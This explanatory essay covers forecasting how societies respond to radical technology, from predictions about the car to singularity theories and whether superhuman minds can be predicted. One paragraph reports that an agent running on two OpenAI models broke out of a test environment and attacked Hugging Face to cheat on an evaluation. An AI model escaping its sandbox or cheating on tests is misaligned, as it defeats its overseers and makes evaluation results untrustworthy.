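# Forecasting how societies respond to radical technological change, and the limits of foresight

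## What it means to forecast a society's response to a new technology

Forecasting how a society will respond to a new technology means predicting what people and institutions will do about it: who will adopt it, what laws governments will pass, which trades will shrink, and which habits will change. This differs from forecasting the technology itself. Some writers have argued that people living before a large enough change cannot foresee life after it. Most recent writing on this limit concerns artificial intelligence, but the question is older and applies to any technology with large effects.

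Science fiction critics often illustrate the difference by saying that a good story should predict the traffic jam as well as the automobile. The line is often attributed to Frederik Pohl, the American writer and magazine editor, as in a 2017 blog post by Rupert that uses it as the title. The oldest version that O'Toole (2025) cites in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution* is from Isaac Asimov, who wrote in 1953 that an automobile was easy to predict in 1880 but a traffic problem was very hard. Asimov returned to the idea in a 1965 essay, quoted in the online discussion *Asimov on science fiction*. In that essay, the predictions that matter are the parking problem, the soap opera (where others had predicted radio) and the nuclear stalemate (where others had predicted the bomb).

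Two other writers O'Toole cites considered more indirect effects. Robert Heinlein remarked in 1966 that plenty of people had foreseen the success of the horseless carriage, but he knew of no writer who had foreseen its effect on American courtship. In 1972 the editor Gardner Dozois ranked such predictions by difficulty, saying that most science fiction can predict the car, some can predict the drive-in cinema, and almost none can predict how the drive-in will change teenagers' sexual behaviour.

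The saying describes what science fiction aims to do more than what it has done. In his lecture *The Ideas In Science Fiction*, Pohl said that the genre could show the "second- and third-order derivatives" of existing trends. He imagined a RAND Corporation analyst and a science fiction writer listening to the Sermon on the Mount. The analyst, with luck, might foresee St Peter's and the Crusades, but only the writer would foresee the Spanish Inquisition, or Thursday night bingo at the local church. Pohl offered no evidence that writers do better, however, and in the same lecture he attributed their successful predictions largely to luck and said that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever calculated how often they were right. Scientific American's *Science Fiction* rates the genre as particularly bad at predicting social change, citing the many 1950s stories in which galactic empires have the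 social arrangements of Eisenhower's America and heroes still smoke cigarettes. In a passage from *Profiles of the Future* that Arsov (2025) reproduces, Arthur C. Clarke confined himself, with a few exceptions, to technology, because he thought prediction was possible only there. He reasoned that scientific extrapolation obeys some general laws, while politics and economics do not.

### Capability forecasts and response forecasts

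A radical transition is a technological change large enough to alter the basic conditions of social life, as farming and industrialisation did. The car by itself was a smaller change than either, but it is a convenient example because its whole history is on record.

A capability forecast predicts what a technology will be able to do, and when. A response forecast predicts what people and institutions will do about the technology, including how they use, regulate, resist or ignore it. Someone in 1895, when petrol carriages were about ten years old, might have made the capability forecast that by 1915 a factory would sell a motor carriage able to carry a family at forty miles an hour. The same person might have made the response forecast that by 1930 American cities would treat the roadway as belonging to drivers and expect people on foot to keep out of it. Ford's Model T, on sale from 1908,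 met the capability forecast early. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Pedestrians Ruled the Streets*, it reached 45 miles an hour at a price that middle-class families could pay. The response forecast would also have been broadly right, but it is harder to see what an observer in 1895 could have based it on. It is also harder to score, because whom a street belongs to is more open to dispute than a car's speed or price.

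Real predictions tend to mix forecasts of technology with forecasts of society's response. Before the World's Columbian Exposition of 1893 in Chicago, the American Press Association asked 74 prominent people what life would be like in a hundred years. Their answers on transport, as listed by the Federal Highway Administration, included the prediction that electric carriages would replace horses. *Has Futurism Failed?*, by Rejeski and Olson, quotes the prediction that every well-to-do man would have a telephone at home. Both are strictly predictions about adoption, and so response forecasts, though they sound like predictions about technology. They are also easy ones, since anyone who expects a machine to beat a horse on speed and cost needs little further insight to guess that people will buy it. The answers that went beyond adoption look worse. One contributor expected the trolley railway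 to solve the overcrowding of cities, and according to the Federal Highway Administration, none of the experts came anywhere near predicting the future of the automobile and the highway.

A forecast of how a society will respond to a new technology can fail by overlooking how people will change their behavior. Human Transit's *the mobile battery problem solved, in 1908! (quote of the week)* reprints a passage from a 1908 magazine article in which Robert D. Heil wrote that trucks running on Thomas Edison's new battery would pull twice the load of an ordinary truck at double the speed, in half the space. He multiplied these gains and promised that downtown congestion would fall to one eighth of its existing level. The arithmetic works if merchants keep moving the same quantity of goods, but faster and cheaper haulage gave them a reason to move more, and gave other people a reason to drive.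 Another forecast from the time of horse-drawn traffic, reproduced by the State Historical Society of Iowa, predicted that removing the horse would make the streets noiseless and practically solve the problem of cleaning them. The manure did disappear, but the noise returned in another form because the writer had not accounted for the number of vehicles that would replace the horses.

Asimov's method guards against this mistake by taking mass car ownership as given and asking what would follow. *Asimov on science fiction* describes how he noticed that commuters who drive into a city must leave their cars somewhere. He then imagined a satire that someone might have written in 1880, "Crunch!", about a man who spends all day looking for a parking spot. The result is a conditional forecast that parking will run short if most families own a car. Stating the condition separates errors about the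 technology from errors about the people. Asimov was working backwards from 1965, however, so he already knew the outcome.

A story by Heinlein is better evidence, since he published it in 1941, before anyone had built an atomic bomb. In "Solution Unsatisfactory", the United States develops a weapon made of radioactive dust. The hero realizes that someone elsewhere will reinvent the dust, ending the American monopoly, and that every country with the weapon will then depend on the goodwill of all the others. Heinlein predicted the stalemate roughly correctly even though he was wrong about the weapon. This suggests that a response forecast can be right even if the capability forecast is wrong, when the response depends more on the parties' situation than on how the device works. But one story picked in hindsight from thousands can't show how often that happens.

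### The near side, the crossing and the far side

The timing of the response also matters, because a forecaster may do well on one period and badly on another. The near side is the period before a transition, the crossing is the transition itself, and the far side is the settled life after it.

For the car, the near side is the horse-drawn city. American Heritage's *Urban Pollution Many Long Years Ago* reports that New York and Brooklyn had 427 blacksmith shops and 262 wheelwrights in 1880, and that Francis V. Greene, an engineer studying the city's traffic, counted 7,811 horse-drawn vehicles on a typical day in 1885. A forecaster in 1895 could have asked blacksmiths, teamsters or aldermen how they would react to news of the motor carriage. The forecaster could also observe their trades, laws and ideas of proper conduct, and shared most of them. Because the people reacting are already familiar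 even though the machine is new, forecasting a near-side reaction is ordinary social forecasting, comparable to guessing how shopkeepers will take a new tax. It can easily go wrong, but there is relevant experience to draw on.

As a society adopts a new technology, the same people act in changing circumstances and react to one another's reactions. Smithsonian Magazine recounts that as middle-class families bought the Model T and began to hit pedestrians with it, the public came to regard drivers as murderers. People still considered it normal to walk in the street and aberrant to drive there. An observer who projected that anger forward would have had good evidence for expecting cities to restrict cars severely, but the forecast would have been wrong.

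By the 1950s, cars were an established part of American life. Another article in American Heritage reports that from 1947 to 1957 the country built 53,000 miles of highway lanes, while Detroit made enough cars to cover 200,000 miles of lane bumper to bumper. It also describes cities spreading into the countryside and decaying at their centres. Many of the adults who lived this way had grown up with cars and had chosen their homes and jobs on the assumption that they would drive. A forecaster in 1895 would have had to predict both these new circumstances and how they would shape people, including their sense of what a street is for. Society's response kept changing even after cars were established. *Putting the Car Before the Horse*, a 2024 review of a century of American motoring, traces it from early technological idealism through a car culture that peaked in the 1950s and 1960s to present-day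 dependency.

### How much a forecaster can fail to know

People who call the future unforeseeable can mean different things. The mildest claim is that nobody can predict the details. No one in 1895 could have drawn the route of a particular expressway, but hardly anyone would dispute that or think it makes planning impossible. A stronger claim is that nobody has reason to think one outcome more likely than another. On this view, an observer in 1895 had no more reason to expect cities to spread out than to become denser. A still stronger claim is that the observer could not have understood the outcome even with a full description of it.

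The car supports only the claim about details. A New Yorker who had sat in a cart among Greene's 7,811 vehicles would have understood a traffic jam at once, and a parking meter after a brief explanation. Forecasters could also judge some of the odds. H. G. Wells published *Anticipations* in 1901, and Rejeski and Olson credit him with being particularly acute about urban sprawl. Larger transitions may be different. The event horizon thesis, which grew out of the writer Vernor Vinge's work on superhuman intelligence, holds that nobody can know anything useful in advance about life after such intelligence arrives. For the thesis to hold, one of the two stronger claims, about odds or about understanding, must be true. These claims also require different evidence. A record of past forecasts, which researchers have compiled for some kinds of social change, bears on whether forecasters can tell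 likely outcomes from unlikely ones. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could have understood an outcome that nobody described to them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) argues in *The Future of Humanity* that predictability is a matter of degree and varies from one aspect of the future to another. He was answering Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who had called predictability "irrelevant" to preparing for the future and recommended learning from experience, watching the present closely and building resilient institutions. Bostrom replied that all three rely on prediction. Lessons from experience help only if they will still apply, and building resilient institutions requires predicting what they will have to withstand.

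His threshold for foresight is low. The future is already predictable to a degree if a forecaster can rule out a single scenario, or has some basis for rating one outcome as more likely than another or for criticising somebody else's probabilities as less reasonable. Asimov's parking problem shows how ruling out one scenario can be useful. A parked car takes up space, so a planner in 1895 could have ruled out a future in which most workers drove to an old city centre and left its streets as clear as before. Heil was still promoting something close to that future in 1908. The planner would not have known whether the city would respond with garages, wider roads, trains or a ban.

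Bostrom also denies that the further future must be harder to predict. It may be very hard to say where a traveller will be one hour into her journey, but quite easy to predict that she will have arrived after five hours. Likewise, an observer in 1895 might have found it easier to predict that machines would eventually replace horses in city haulage than to predict whether steam, electricity or petrol would lead in 1905.

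The example works, however, because the traveller has a destination and the forecaster knows it. Bostrom offers something similar for technology. Under his Technological Completion Conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. He offers no counterpart for how societies respond. He notes that having a capability does not imply using it in a particular way, or at all, and that the factors that decide its uses are often hard to predict. His case for seeing far ahead therefore applies mostly to forecasts of capabilities. It extends to responses only where some steady pressure outlasts the fluctuations, as when faster transport keeps giving people the option of living further from their work.

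### Expecting the future to differ

For most of history, people would hardly have asked how their society would respond to a new technology. The economist Robert Heilbroner, as summarised by Bostrom, divided humanity's expectations of the worldly future into three phases. In the first, which covers all of prehistory and most of recorded history, people expected material, technological and economic conditions to stay as they were. The rulers of the first stratified societies dreamed of triumph and feared ruin, but they left no record of thinking that the material life of the masses, or even their own, might change. In the second phase, from about the start of the eighteenth century, people in the industrialising world came to expect that science and reason would improve their future. In the third, mostly since the Second World War, people have combined that hope with foreboding about impersonal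 and hazardous forces. Rejeski and Olson also date the shift to the second phase to the eighteenth century, when technological change became fast enough for people to see its effects within a single lifetime.

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck described the same turn with two terms in *Futures Past* (1979). The "space of experience" is the past that people carry with them, both in their own memories and in what earlier generations handed down. The "horizon of expectation" is the future as it figures in their present hopes, fears and plans. In the peasant world of early modern Europe the two nearly coincided, since children could expect to live much as their grandparents had, and expectations of something wholly different were mainly about the next world. Koselleck argues that in modern times expectations have moved steadily further from experience. This gives people a reason to forecast,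 but it also makes some of their experience less useful for forecasting. A New Yorker of 1895 had seen the telephone and the electric streetcar arrive, and so had good grounds to expect that something would replace the horse, but could remember very little that suggested what the street would be like afterwards.

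## What the singularity and event horizon metaphors claim

Writers who expect a coming change to make past experience useless as a guide to the future have borrowed the terms "singularity" and "event horizon" to describe it. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero, where it has no finite value. In physics, an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole within which nothing, including light, can escape. People now apply both terms to the arrival of superhuman artificial intelligence, often interchangeably. Over the years, people have used them to make several different claims, only some of which are about what anyone can foresee.

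### From Maxwell to Altman

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell applied the idea to human affairs in an 1873 essay on free will. He used the term "singular points" for unstable situations, where a tiny cause has a large effect. His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest and a small word that starts a war. Someone who knows the state of such a system almost exactly still can't predict what it will do. Maxwell thought that singular points were common and that more complex beings had more of them. The limit on foresight he described doesn't depend on progress speeding up, so it applies in quiet periods as well as revolutionary ones.

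The American historian Henry Adams, by contrast, thought acceleration made the future calculable. In "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter of the autobiography he printed privately in 1907, he estimated that the power people got from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. In a 1909 essay he proposed that each phase of history lasts, in years, the square root of the length of the phase before it. He dated a mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900. The next phase would then last about 17 years and the one after it about four, bringing human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. He calculated that if the mechanical phase lasted a hundred years longer, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

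The word "singularity" comes from a conversation between the mathematician John von Neumann and his friend Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled it in a 1958 tribute quoted in Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Accelerating technology, they thought, seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes close to every possible value, but one remembered sentence is too little evidence to tell whether von Neumann had that in mind. Ulam reports a prediction that human affairs will change fundamentally, but he does not say whether anyone could predict how.

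In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. He also thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

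The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge combined this mechanism with a claim about knowledge. In a short piece for *Omni* magazine in 1983, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared the transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought the world would then pass far beyond human understanding, making realistic fiction about an interstellar future impossible. Vinge (1993) set out the idea at length in *Technological Singularity*, where he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He added that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He believed von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, but he expected that progress without superhuman minds would bring only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

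However, Vinge did not treat the wall as completely opaque. The 1993 essay names some early symptoms to watch for and makes several suggestions about what lies on the far side. Human extinction is one possibility. Competition would favour machines without strict built-in rules, and a world of superhuman minds would still have uses for human-level automation. Vinge also thought the best guesses would come from considering minds that are better than human ones, not just faster. All of this meets Bostrom's low threshold for foresight.

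Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, a 2025 blog post, that humanity was already past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. He seems to have meant that the process was under way and would not reverse, rather than that the future could not be foreseen, because most of the post depends on predicting it. He wrote that robots might be doing tasks in the physical world by 2027, that whole classes of jobs would disappear, and that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

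*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Altman saying on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and reports that Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. Both remarks came within days of an incident in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, replied that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson and Altman could agree on the facts of the incident and still disagree about whether the singularity has arrived, because they define it differently.

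### Three claims under one name

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. Three describe growth, in which technology accelerates, improves itself, or reaches the point where acceleration gives way to slowing down. Four describe an event: a feedback loop in which smarter systems build still smarter ones, the emergence of superintelligence, a shift to a new form of organisation, or a crisis caused by growing complexity. One is that observers can no longer predict the future from what they know. The last is literally infinite progress in a finite time, which Sandberg says few if any people find plausible.

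He sees three main groups among these: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, and a prediction horizon. A prediction horizon is the time after which a given observer's forecasts do no better than chance or a simple default, such as assuming that nothing will change. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) divides the subject in the same way, into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

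| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will create a future that differs in kind from the present | Only an equally intelligent mind can predict a superhuman one, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable |
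| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can create still smarter minds | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence rises far above the human level before it reaches physical limits |

Yudkowsky points out that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends the present trend in computing power to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds will neither make prediction impossible nor speed up the trend. He regards the event horizon as the original meaning of "singularity" because he credits Vinge with coining the term, but von Neumann's remark is older and closer to the first school.

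Each of the three claims can hold without the others. Technological change can accelerate without superhuman minds, and acceleration can make forecasting easier. If the power from coal really doubled every ten years for sixty years, an observer in 1900 had a better basis for predicting the next decade's figure than if growth had been erratic.

An intelligence explosion could begin in a stagnant economy, as long as somebody built the first machine able to improve on its own design. Its timing could also be predictable. In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published a model in which machines join the community of human computer scientists, and the community's growth shortens the time that computing power per dollar takes to double. In Sandberg's example, this doubling initially takes four years. The size of the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years at one level of spending on AI, and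 after 21.51 years at a hundredth of that level. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they show that a runaway process can have a calculable date. The model does not cover what the rest of society would be doing in the meantime.

A prediction horizon can exist even in a system that isn't growing. Sandberg describes an economic model by Hamacher in which the quantity on the market sets the price, and the price then sets the next quantity. With some supply and demand curves, the market never settles, and small errors in measuring it grow exponentially. If an error of 0.1% doubles every month, it passes 100% after ten months and the forecast is useless. Measuring ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only a little over three months. Maxwell's rock on the mountainside is similar.

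Evidence for one of these claims is therefore not automatically evidence for another. Rapid progress in AI, or even a clear intelligence explosion, would not by itself establish the event horizon thesis.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The mathematics helps to explain why people connect acceleration with a limit on foresight. In exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its size:

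dx/dt = kx

Dividing both sides by x and integrating gives x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. If x₀ is 1 and k is 0.1 per year, x is about 1.6 after five years, 2.7 after ten and 148 after fifty. It doubles every 6.9 years for as long as the growth lasts, but it is finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth the rate depends on the square of x, for example because each person both adds to the total and makes everyone else more productive:

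dx/dt = kx²

Dividing by x² and integrating gives x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). With the same starting values, this is 1/(1 − 0.1t), so x reaches 2 after 5 years, 4 after 7.5 years and 8 after 8.75 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into ten years. At ten years the denominator is zero and x has no finite value, which mathematicians call a singularity.

Sandberg discusses the general case, dx/dt = gx^φ. If the exponent φ is greater than 1, however slightly, x becomes infinite at a finite date. With the same starting values, this happens after ten years if φ is 2 and after a thousand years if φ is 1.01.

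No real population or economy becomes infinite, so the model must stop being true by the date of the singularity. Sandberg compares this to theories of gravity, where infinities mark the limits of the theory but are no reason to reject it elsewhere. A forecaster can infer that something will change by that date, but needs another source to learn what will change and what will follow.

An exponential curve has no special date. From every point on it, the stretch ahead looks steep and the stretch behind looks flat, as Altman notes when he describes progress as "one smooth curve". This fits badly with his opening claim about an event horizon, which would have to be a special point on the curve.

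### The population forecast of 1960

In the 1960 *Science* article "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois applied hyperbolic growth to the world's population. They argued that humans are an exception among living things, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Crowding increases competition in other species, but people can communicate and cooperate to solve problems, so a larger population might grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer later built a model on a similar idea, in which more people produce more inventions and better technology supports more people.

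Von Foerster and his co-authors fitted their equation to 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years and obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that this amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until doomsday. The fraction 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November, which is where the exact date came from, although the authors gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

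The table compares the formula with the World Bank figures in the St. Louis Fed's *Population, Total for World*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For about three decades, the formula predicted too few people. SciTechDaily reports that its predictions were more accurate than those of most demographers through the 1970s and 1980s, and in 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The real population fell below the formula's curve only around 1993.

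The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. The formula requires growth to accelerate from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990. The World Bank figures imply growth of just over 2% a year in the 1960s and 1.7% by 1990, with the real rate dropping below the formula's around 1975. Although growth was no longer accelerating, the forecast still looked good for nearly twenty years after that, because the population had already risen above the formula's curve.

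It stopped because people began having fewer children. Our World in Data's *The global decline of the fertility rate* puts the world average at 5 children per woman until 1965 and below 2.5 today. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, points out that the scientists were right to assume that human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed. Their capability forecast held up, but the response forecast in their curve failed because it assumed that people with more food and better technology would keep multiplying ever faster.

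The authors presented doomsday as what would happen if growth continued as before, and they recommended cutting the birth rate by about half. According to SciTechDaily, the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. But the formula could not be used to judge how likely such a change was. It matched two thousand years of population estimates with a typical error of 7%, yet nothing in that record pointed to a change in family size that took about a generation.

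The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg summarises, found that a series of exponential phases fits two million years of world output better than a hyperbola does. The phases are hunting, farming and industry, in which output doubled every 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years respectively. Growth is roughly constant within each phase, then jumps to a rate about a hundred times faster. It never becomes infinite, though Hanson suggests that another jump could come this century. On this view, people have already lived through two singularities, in the sense of shifts to a new form of society, first to farming and then to industry.

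### What an event horizon hides

A black hole has a singularity at its centre, where general relativity predicts infinite density and so stops being usable. Its event horizon is further out. For a black hole that does not rotate, the horizon is a sphere with a radius of about three kilometres per solar mass. Nothing becomes infinite at the horizon, but light from inside it can't get out, so nothing that happens inside can ever affect an observer outside.

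A traveller crossing the horizon of a large black hole would notice nothing special. The danger in falling comes from the difference in gravity between her head and feet, which is smaller at the horizon of a larger black hole. At ten solar masses, the difference at the horizon is roughly twenty million times the Earth's gravity, and the stretching would tear her apart before she got there. At four million solar masses, about the mass of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, it is around a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, too little to feel. After crossing, she would still see light from outside, but she could not turn back or send a message home.

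Altman's use of the metaphor matches this fairly well. He writes that life so far is much less weird than it seems it should be, which is how a crossing would feel to the traveller. But whether society really has passed a point of no return is a factual question that the metaphor can't settle. His evidence that it has is a set of self-reinforcing loops, such as AI tools that speed up AI research and profits that pay for more data centres, but loops like these may be powerful and still be possible to stop.

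The analogy gives less support to the event horizon thesis. An outside observer can't see into a black hole because no signal comes out. But forecasters never receive signals from the future, even when predicting next week's bread prices. They reason from what they know now, and physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole in the same way. General relativity implies that a traveller who falls into a non-rotating black hole of four million solar masses will reach the centre within about a minute of crossing the horizon. Nobody outside could watch this happen, but the calculation works at the horizon and breaks down only at the singularity. Vinge's 1983 comparison with the centre of a black hole is therefore a better fit for the claim that prediction becomes impossible.

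A black hole's horizon also hides everything behind it equally, but some aspects of a society's future are easier to predict than others, as Bostrom argued.

### A horizon that moves

A traveller crosses an event horizon at a single moment, but a society goes through radical technological change over years or decades, with some people far ahead of others, and it learns on the way. Someone who had watched families buy cars until 1925 could foresee more of the suburbs of the 1950s than anyone could in 1895. The transhumanist writer Alexander Chislenko used the phrase "concept horizon" for a limit on foresight that moves forward with the observer, like the horizon seen from a ship.

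How much this helps depends on how fast the change is. Suppose forecasters can see two doublings of some quantity ahead. On the exponential curve above, which doubles every 6.9 years, they can always see almost 14 years ahead. On the hyperbolic curve, they can see 7.5 years ahead at the start, 3.75 years ahead after five years, and less than two years ahead after seven and a half. Their horizon keeps moving forward but never gets past the tenth year. Real growth would depart from the hyperbola before then, but the time to prepare could become very short first.

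Altman expects the changes to feel "impressive but manageable" to the people living through them. He asks readers to consider how a description of 2025's AI would have sounded in 2020. The comparison is decent evidence that people get used to new technology quickly. It also suggests that most of them had not seen it coming, and people can get used to a change without having been able to predict it.

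A horizon of foresight that moves forward with time is most useful to people who can wait. A family unsure about cars in 1900 could put off buying one until it knew more. But a government deciding whether to allow something it could not later undo would have to decide beforehand, with whatever it could foresee then.

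## Whether people can predict minds more capable than their own

Neither fast growth nor the physics of black holes shows that the far side of a transition is unknowable. The main argument for the event horizon thesis is about minds instead. People can often predict one another because they think in similar ways, but a superhuman mind might think in ways that nobody on the near side shares. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

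1. After the transition, superhuman minds will direct events.
2. No mind can predict the choices of a mind far more capable than itself.
3. If nobody can predict a mind's choices, nobody can predict their results.
4. Therefore, people on the near side can know nothing useful about the far side.

Vinge relied mostly on a comparison with animals, but this is roughly the reasoning behind it.

### The goldfish and Mark Twain

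Vinge first encountered the problem as a writer. After "Bookworm, Run!", his 1966 story about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence, he wanted to write one about the first amplified human. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI, reproduces his account of trying something similar. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

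In a 2012 interview with Wired, *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said that past inventions had unexpected consequences, but people could understand them once they appeared. He said that if a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, Twain would come up to speed in a day or two, but nobody could explain the same world to a goldfish. Vinge thought that ordinary people would be in the goldfish's position after superhuman minds arrived.

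The goldfish comparison fits only some kinds of superhuman mind. In 1993 Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a person's that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would differ in some deeper way. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. A sped-up human mind might do a year's thinking in a minute, but Twain could still follow its conclusions, and he would be in the goldfish's position only with a strongly superhuman mind.

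It also matters who is trying to understand. In a 2008 conversation published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge placed himself closer to the event horizon view than most people. He also recalled a 1982 objection from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who said that the transition would seem smooth to anyone taking part in it and that he intended to "ride that curve". Vinge accepted that his claim might not matter to people who became more intelligent along the way. This does not help forecasters before the transition, who have to make their predictions without that added intelligence.

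The goldfish comparison is mainly about understanding, while the event horizon thesis is about prediction. Twain could not have predicted much of the twenty-first century in 1885, but he could have understood it if someone had shown it to him.

### Whether superhuman minds would direct events

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the singularity, because he thought conversations about the idea wandered too much to examine it properly. Thirteen did so, Vinge replied to each, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Participants objected most often to Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Vinge noticed that they differed from his usual critics, who doubted that anyone could build a mind equal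 to a human one.

The philosopher Max More doubted that minds more capable than humans would transform the world quickly, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and slower machines. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity seemed to improve, because companies first had to reorganise their work around them.

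Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, similarly thought that any group that raced ahead would still depend on everyone else for its physical needs. Vinge replied that it would probably soon have its own infrastructure. He later told Orban that a takeoff lasting about a hundred hours was frightening but not as implausible as most of his friends believed. He cited the Slammer worm, a malicious program that he recalled reaching all the vulnerable computers in the world within about 20 minutes. The worm is evidence that software can spread quickly through machines that people have already built and connected, but it has little bearing on how long it takes to build a factory or change a law.

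More's argument is mainly about the transition to superhuman minds. A slower transition would give people more time to watch and adjust, but even if it took fifty years, superhuman minds could still direct events at the end of it.

The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superhuman machines would direct events at all. He defined a dominant AI as one that takes control of every area people care about controlling, and he saw no reason to assume that intelligence leads to this. He gave the example of Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. People and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they mostly don't compete for the same things. If superhuman machines occupied some niche that people hardly use, much of human life might go on as before and be as predictable as it is now. Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria and suggested that the machines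 might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, though he worried that some less capable ones would stay behind.

However, a more capable party can displace a weaker one without wanting to dominate it. Cars displaced city horses because people had found a better use for the streets. Nielsen's examples show that the dominance of superhuman minds is uncertain, but they do not make it unlikely. The premise that superhuman minds will direct events also poses a problem for the event horizon thesis, because it is itself a useful forecast about life after the transition.

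### A wall or a fog

Hanson's main target was the goldfish comparison. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of abstract thought, so we can learn little from its failure about creatures that can think abstractly. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Language made people general in this sense. People can also use sciences such as neuroscience, computer science and the study of animal behaviour to reason about minds unlike their own. Hanson saw "no sharp horizon", only a view that gradually fades into a fog of possibilities, as views of the future usually do.

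Another participant, Damien Sullivan, compared the gap between people and superhuman minds to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. The larger machine has about four thousand times the memory, but both can in principle run the same kinds of program. He thought an open-minded person could understand anything a superhuman mind did, given enough time and data.

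The weakness of this argument is the phrase "given enough time". A forecast that takes ten thousand years to produce is useless, and some ideas may have too many parts for one person to hold in mind. Hanson answered that groups already understand things that none of their members do. For example, a company can build an airliner even if no one there understands every part of it.

Recent work on chess gives Hanson's view some experimental support. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, using example positions with solutions. All four improved at solving such positions. The study is small, but it suggests that even the best human players can learn something from a mind stronger than theirs. However, the grandmasters learned from a machine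 that already existed, and a forecaster working before such a machine exists would have to work out the new concepts without that help.

In an open discussion by email (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney suggested that people might predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour without coming close to understanding the thoughts behind it. He drew an analogy with insects. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, but its instinct to avoid large animals works reasonably well on humans, some of whom would catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside people for most of history. However, those instincts evolved over many generations, as insects that responded wrongly died. People would have no such record to rely on when making their first predictions about superhuman minds.

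Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he increasingly found a more moderate picture plausible. He noted that the conscious part of a human mind is probably a small fraction of what goes on in it. A superhuman mind might have a conscious part not much deeper than a person's, supported by extraordinarily good intuition. He was ready to defend a version of his thesis in which superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

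Hanson found that hard to object to. He wrote on 7 September that he was now mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, and he turned to how soon and how fast the change would come. Nine days later he complained that Vinge's singularity seemed to mean only that big changes would follow the arrival of superhumans.

### Predicting the result without the moves

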